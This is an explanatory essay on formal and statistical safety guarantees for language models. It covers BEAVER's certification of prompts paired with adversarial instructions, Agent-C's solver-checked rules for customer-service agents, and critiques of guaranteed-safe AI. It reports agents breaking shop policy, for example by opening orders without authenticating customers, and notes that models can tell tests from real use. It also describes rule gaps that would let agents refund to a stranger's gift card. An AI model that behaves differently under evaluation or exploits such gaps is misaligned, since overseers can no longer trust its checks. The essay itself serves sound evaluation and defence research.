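Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each task. The oracles checked for real email addresses from a leaked corpus, insecure C or C++ code, and toxic language. Every prompt paired an ordinary test request with adversarial instructions meant to provoke a violation.

The baseline was a verifier that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. It is also sound, but it wastes effort whenever it draws the same response twice. On toxicity, across the five models, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the baseline did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, although the baseline needed 13 times as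 many passes. The large gap on toxicity is probably due in part to the oracle, which rejects a response as soon as any beginning of it is toxic. BEAVER can then discard every response with that beginning at once, while the baseline subtracts one complete response at a time.

The researchers also compared BEAVER with a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues, which computes only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response and so can never certify a prompt as safe. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 as risky, while the researchers' reimplementation of the Nazeri method certified 20.

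Wadhwa and colleagues had drawn the 300 prompts at random from a larger set, so they could derive statistical certificates from the counts. The table gives the number of prompts that BEAVER certified as risky, with the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share it would certify in the larger set.

| Model | Toxicity: risky prompts | Toxicity: interval | Insecure code: risky prompts | Insecure code: interval |
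|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 13.8–22.8% | 103 | 29.0–40.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 90.3–96.1% | 117 | 33.4–44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 83.0–90.9% | 120 | 34.4–45.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 | 25.8–36.6% | 97 | 27.1–37.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 89.5–95.6% | 155 | 45.9–57.4% |

The models differ far more on toxicity than on code, and a low risk on one task doesn't imply a low risk on the other. The prompts were designed to cause trouble, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The upper ends of the intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. Some open prompts may be risky too, and on insecure code it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 open. For Qwen3-4B, cutting the tolerance to a tenth reduced the open prompts on that task to 99 but took about five times as much computation.

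The sets of prompts are also small. The toxicity set has 5,000 prompts, made from 50 requests with 100 adversarial contexts each. BEAVER took about four seconds per prompt in a run of 300, checking 32 at a time. At that rate it could have checked all 5,000 in about six hours, with no need for a confidence interval. Sampling becomes necessary when a distribution has too many prompts to list.

In a further experiment, the researchers examined two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They looked for cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle but BEAVER certified the answer as risky. This happened for 11 of 49 such drafts from one model and 80 of 164 from the other. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the line where the insecure code would go, and the answer included that line. The mismatch therefore doesn't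 necessarily mean that the models replaced secure code with insecure code.

### How far BEAVER's bounds reach

BEAVER's most serious restriction is response length. It considered at most 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, which is about a sentence or a few lines of code, while current models often write thousands of tokens in a single reply. A response that reached the limit counted as complete, so anything harmful after that point did not affect the result. The number of branches grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer responses to future work.

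BEAVER also needs the probability of every next token, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface, though the company could. The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities (temperature 1). A service that makes likely tokens even more likely, or always picks the most likely one, would need a separate analysis because it has a different distribution of responses. The probabilities also varied slightly between runs, which is one reason repeating a test moved up to two prompts from one category to another.

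BEAVER's verdicts depend on the oracle's accuracy. For toxicity, the oracle was the Detoxify classifier with a cut-off score of 0.5, and for code it was a list of 64 patterns associated with known kinds of insecure programming. If a response contains a vulnerability that matches none of the patterns, BEAVER adds the response's probability to the lower bound and may then certify the prompt as safe.

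## Singh's case for formal guarantees, and the objections

Singh claims more for formal methods in his talks than he tries to prove in any one paper. In the abstract of *Formal Methods for the Era of LLMs*, a talk he gave in Hong Kong in 2025, he complained that people often dismiss these methods as "too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for frontier models, the most capable current AI systems. He reused the phrase for two talks in 2026.

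The first was on 14 May, in a monthly seminar series on "Guaranteed Safe AI". In his abstract, which Lummis (2026) posted in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, Singh blamed this attitude for developers' reliance on less rigorous methods, namely benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and red teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour). He said his group's methods give stronger guarantees about untested cases. He called formal verification a "necessary foundation" for reliable systems and said the results make "sustained, substantial investment" necessary.

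He used the word "necessary" only there. In Hong Kong, he called formal methods a "principled foundation" for better and safer systems. He used the same phrase in *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, his keynote on 15 June 2026 at a workshop of the programming-language conference PLDI. Examples in which formal methods help are enough to support this milder claim, but showing that formal methods are necessary requires an argument that nothing else would be enough, and none of the three abstracts contains one.

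Singh is right that a statistical certificate covers more than a benchmark score, which describes only a model's answers to the listed questions. The certificate also covers untried prompts from the stated distribution. But this advantage comes from random sampling, so anyone who drew benchmark questions at random from a defined population could compute the same confidence interval.

Red teaming has a different purpose from certification, because a red team can look for dangerous prompts outside any distribution the certifier specified. A certificate can measure how often a known kind of attack works, but someone still has to discover new kinds. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that human experts and attack algorithms consistently elicit harmful behaviour from frontier systems, although red teams sometimes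 miss vulnerabilities.

Singh also co-leads the Science and Technology Working Group at the University of Illinois System's Institute of Government and Public Affairs (IGPA) with Jeremy Riel. According to IGPA's *Science And Technology* page, the group prioritizes AI, especially generative AI, and wants to inform AI policy in Illinois. The page lists the group's aims, such as workforce development and safe adoption, but no policy position of Singh's own. His call for investment is the closest he comes to a policy position in the three abstracts.

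### Agent-C

In the June keynote, Singh named three uses for formal methods. The first is to certify models, as BEAVER and the statistical certificates do. The second is to guide generation by checking a model's output against a specification while the model is still writing it. The third is to train safer models and build agents that provably obey constraints. An agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund.

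*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues including Singh (2025), presents Agent-C, which guides generation to build such an agent. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as "authenticate the customer before opening the order". A filter that checks each action separately can't enforce this rule, because whether opening an order is harmful depends on what came before.

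In one test, a customer called Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera. The shop's policy tells the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Under DynaGuard, a safeguard that uses a second language model to judge the first, the agent opened the order at once and revealed its details. The Agent-C rule for this case allows the agent to open an order only if:

- it has already looked up a user by email address, and the lookup succeeded
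- that user owns the order
- the order exists

Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of all tool calls so far with their inputs, outputs and the relevant database entries. When the model begins to write a new call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the rule into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether such a formula can be true, then checks whether the longer trace would break the rule. If so, Agent-C blocks the call, makes that choice less likely and has the model try again until it writes a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

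If a company hides its model's token probabilities, Agent-C regenerates the whole call instead of only the faulty part. The guarantee is the same because it depends on the check, not the model, whose weights Agent-C never examines.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. They measured conformance (how often the agent followed the rules) and utility (how often it completed the task). The table gives their results for two leading models of 2025.

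| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models broke the rules far more often. Without a safeguard, their average conformance was 38%. DynaGuard raised it to 74%, a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec to 82%, and Agent-C to 100%.

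### Safety and performance

In both the Hong Kong abstract and the June keynote, Singh said that formal methods can produce models that are safer and perform better. According to an attendee's notes, he was less optimistic in another talk in 2025, saying that safety and performance conflict in most domains and that developers have to decide how much risk to accept. The two views are compatible if the size of the conflict depends on the guarantee.

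Certified training makes image classifiers easier to verify but usually less accurate on ordinary images. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the error anywhere in the ball around the example, often with interval analysis, and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound. Of the two CIFAR10 networks mentioned earlier, the one certified for larger changes was much less accurate.

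According to the attendee's notes, Singh's example of certified training came from next-generation wireless communication. The system used variational autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a partly random code and then reconstruct it. Because of the randomness, a guarantee has to limit the probability of a large error when someone disturbs the input. Singh's stated goal of both high performance and strong guarantees is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a guarantee can be added without reducing performance.

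Agent-C seems to be better evidence for his optimism, since utility rose along with conformance. But part of the rise in utility follows from how it is defined. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so an unrestricted agent that pleases a customer by breaking a rule gets no credit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, conformance rose by 22.6 percentage points and utility by 3.4, so in most cases where Agent-C prevented a violation, the agent probably still didn't complete the task.

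*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls a similar problem the "verifier tax". In one study using τ-bench, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to finish their tasks safely. Agent-C has an advantage over simple blocking because it makes the model look for a permitted alternative. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. That model had much more room to improve than the two in the table, and newer models that break fewer rules may gain less.

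### Can a proof cover harm in the world?

Much of the public criticism of formal methods in AI safety concerns a more ambitious programme than Singh's. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. Singh did not co-write the paper, although he spoke in a seminar series about the idea. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the programme, states that it does not defend every use of formal methods.

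Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that even with a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. His example was a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that come with safety proofs. As he understood it, the machine would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which would take knowledge that biologists are nowhere near having.

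*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the same objection with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the code, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. The paper quotes an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of that risk.

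Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and whether a chatbot's answer misinforms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do with it. Even with a valid proof, a customer has no simple way to check that the remote system they are using is the one the proof describes.

Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered both critics. He said they had misread the DNA proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the machine would refuse everything else. The proof would only have to show that nobody can get past the gatekeeper. He also argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, as chip designers already do by following strict design rules. He thinks the difficulty of verification makes it more urgent, since a complex system without a proof probably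 has flaws and a powerful AI would find them.

His answer works where people can list the permitted actions in advance. The proof is then much easier, but it doesn't cover the board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe. Scientists would also need approval for every new sequence. The approach wouldn't work for a chatbot, because nobody can list all the harmless answers.

Agent-C is a gatekeeper of this kind, and none of Singh's certificates depends on a model of the physical world, so the objection to world models does not apply to his theorems. A smaller version of it still applies, because every specification stands in for something that people care about and can represent it badly. The rule for Sofia Li's order treats a customer as authenticated once the agent has found an account for an email address, so anyone who knows hers could pass the check. The rule as printed also does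 not recognise identification by name and postcode, which the shop's policy allows.

A second rule in the paper has a similar gap. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool does its own check, the rule would permit a refund to a stranger's gift card, and Agent-C would still report 100% conformance.

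Mistakes like these become more likely when a model writes the rules. Kamath and colleagues found that frontier models can translate ordinary English into Agent-C's language. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, however, such translations are usually well formed but much less often correct in meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance.

### Can a proof cover the network?

Hatfield-Dodds made another objection that applies more directly to DeepPoly. He said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the actual system. The claim about floating-point numbers is too strong for ordinarily trained image classifiers, where Murray found false certificates only for minute perturbations. The claim about size is hard to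 dispute, since even the image-recognition transformers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny by comparison.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls proving things about the learned network a "nonstarter". It cites an earlier project, Compact Proofs, in which the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, even for a toy transformer. DeepPoly's running time also grows with the cube of the width. Omohundro agrees with the critics that such proofs are unlikely to be practical for transformers, and wrote that this is why he favours gatekeepers.

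Singh's recent work avoids the obstacle in much the same way. BEAVER, the statistical certificates and Agent-C all use a model's outputs or token probabilities rather than its weights, which is how BEAVER could handle a model with 70 billion parameters. He is right that "unscalable" describes these methods poorly, but they scale because they prove something different. DeepPoly's guarantee covers every input in a region, while BEAVER's covers a single prompt, a statistical certificate covers one distribution, and Agent-C covers only the rules that someone has written.

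The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities by scientists, companies and governments. Its first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), said that quantitative and formal methods might become a strong foundation for safe systems, but that current methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The July 2026 edition, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, repeats the point about current methods almost word for word. BEAVER and Agent-C had by then been public for about seven months. Bengio and colleagues add that such methods are not yet common or practical for frontier systems.

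None of this contradicts a particular certificate, since a bound on one prompt can be correct without giving strong assurance about the model as a whole, but it weakens the case for calling today's methods a foundation. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can now often distinguish tests from real use. A certificate for artificial prompts would still hold for those prompts, but it would be weaker evidence about real use if the model behaves differently on requests it classifies as genuine.

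### Proofs about code

The fastest progress of 2026 came in proofs about ordinary software, including code that AI writes. Programmers can often state exactly what a piece of code should do, such as never reading outside its own memory. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries. Anthropic's account, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), gives the example of a proof that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

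A separate program checks every step of these proofs, so people can trust them without trusting Claude. The proofs also provide no information about how Claude behaves. In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds already favoured using AI to write verified software, but he did not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects machine learning to remain better than explicit programs at many tasks, and the risks of those learned systems would remain.

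*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by the British research agency ARIA that aims to verify the software that runs language models for users. This software uses elaborate shortcuts, such as processing many requests together and reusing earlier results. The researchers want to prove that the fast version computes the same function as a simple reference version. Such a proof would rule out errors in the shortcuts, but a model that runs exactly as intended can still give a harmful answer.

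Like Singh, Dalrymple and colleagues want more investment in formal guarantees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Much of its argument is that AI coding agents could make it affordable to verify the infrastructure around AI systems. This supports Singh's case most directly for tools like Agent-C, which use ordinary code to determine which of a model's actions to allow.
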